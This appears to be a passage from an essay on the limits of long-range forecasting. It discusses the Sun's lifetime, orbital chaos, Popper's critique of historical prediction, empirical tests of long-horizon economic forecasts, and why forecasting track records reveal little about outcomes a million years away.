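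lifetime = 0.1 × 0.007 × Mc² / L

where M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light and L is the power the Sun gives off. The answer is about 10 billion years, of which 4.6 billion have passed.

Physicists can forecast the Sun's future because they know the laws involved, and because a star's future depends mainly on its mass and composition. The Sun also corrects small disturbances. If fusion speeds up slightly, the core expands and cools, which slows fusion down again. The Sun also contains about 10^57 particles, whose individual differences average out.

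In *Fireside Friday* (2021), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that people's differences do not cancel out over long periods, as a theory must assume if it treats all members of an elite as interchangeable. He compares people to used cars. Two cars of the same model and year can have completely different histories of accidents and repairs, and people vary far more than cars do. If one general's decision can start a war, the war can change what every later general has to decide.

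People also respond to forecasts. If governments believe that a country will soon have a nuclear bomb, they may impose sanctions or attack its laboratories, and this response may make the forecast fail. Good forecasters try to allow for this. One participant in Tetlock's 1997 study expected Israel and the United States to make it difficult to build a bomb in the Middle East.

Even systems governed by known physical laws can be hard to predict far ahead. The astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to only about 150 metres after 10 million years, but to 150 million kilometres after 100 million years. We therefore can't know where in its orbit the Earth will be on a given day 100 million years from now, though we can be almost certain it will still be about as far from the Sun as it is today.

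Even the forecast for the Sun assumes that nobody interferes with it. A civilization that can dismantle Mercury might also learn to remove gas from its star, making the star burn more slowly and last longer. If intelligence becomes as powerful as proponents of the cosmic trend claim, parts of astronomy will be as hard to predict as politics, because they will depend on what civilizations choose to do.

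### What we can still say about long-run history

Popper's argument that nobody can foretell discoveries still has defenders. Masrani uses it against longtermism in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, and discusses the reply that astronomers and climate scientists make successful long-run predictions. The reply is correct, but whether it helps longtermists depends on which predictions they need.

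In *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, Deutsch goes further and argues that we can't even assign probabilities to future outcomes, because we don't know what the possible outcomes are. The nuclear specialists' success counts against this as a general rule, but they were forecasting which of two outcomes that everyone understood would happen, a test explosion or none. Deutsch's point is much stronger for the distant future, when the most important possibilities may be ones nobody has thought of.

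In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Anders Sandberg (2021) argued that Popper's criticism goes too far. He discussed which forms of prediction are possible and how to study the long-range future so that evidence can prove claims about it wrong.

Physical limits are the safest basis for long-range forecasts. For example, we can predict that no probe launched this century will reach the Andromeda galaxy within two million years, because the galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. No political change or new engine will alter that, unless we are wrong that nothing can travel faster than light. Such a prediction rules out many futures, but we can't use it to determine which of the others will happen.

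We can also look for features of societies that stay the same while the details change. Rozov (1997) suggests that historians can answer Popper by looking for stable combinations of limited laws instead of one law of history. A good candidate for a limited law is that parents tend to have fewer children once most children survive. This has held in many countries with different religions and governments, and anyone who had taken it seriously in 1960 would have doubted that population growth could keep accelerating.

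Finally, we can forecast a range instead of a single value. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested this on 136 economic data series, most running from the 1870s to 2020. They applied six simple statistical models to the first 48 years of each series to forecast a range for its average over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the exercise. Well-judged ranges should contain the true average 68 per cent of the time.

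For economic growth and similar series, a model that only assumes each year partly resembles the last did reasonably well. Half of its success rates were between 61 and 80 per cent over 10 years, and between 53 and 78 per cent over 25. These periods included the Depression and the Second World War, so the forecast ranges were tested against very large shocks. Over 50 years, none of the models did well. That result is less certain than it seems, because the century after the first 48 years contains only two 50-year periods that don't overlap.

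### From twenty-five years to a million

Tetlock and colleagues measured how fast accuracy declined and extended the line. They projected that after a little over 50 years, forecasts about borders would be no better than saying 50 per cent to everything, while the nuclear specialists would still do better than that after 100. But they fitted the curve to only three horizons, the longest of them 25 years. Always saying 50 per cent is also a very low standard for rare events. Someone who predicted in every case that no country would go nuclear would have had an error score of 0.12 over 25 years, less than half the score for always saying 50 per cent.

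A million years is 40,000 times as long as their longest test, and differences too small for us to detect today become decisive over that time. Suppose one person thinks humanity has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out each year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in a million. If these risks stay constant, the first should expect a 0.005 per cent chance of humanity surviving for a million years and the second a 37 per cent chance. But if humanity survives the next 25 years, the likelihood ratio in favour of the lower risk will be about 1.0002, so we can learn almost nothing in a working lifetime about which of them is right.

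We also can't simply ask the people with the best records. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 40 per cent chance of nuclear war within a century, and the others gave 42 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, the people who did best on the early questions did not hold clearly different views from the other participants about the risks of the coming century.

A forecaster's record can help more with the early steps of a long argument than with the later ones. Someone might predict that machines will do most AI research by 2035, and that those machines' descendants will fill the galaxy within ten million years. If the first prediction comes true, we should give more weight to this person's forecasts about AI in the following decade, but we will have learned very little about what the descendants would want or whether anything would stop them.
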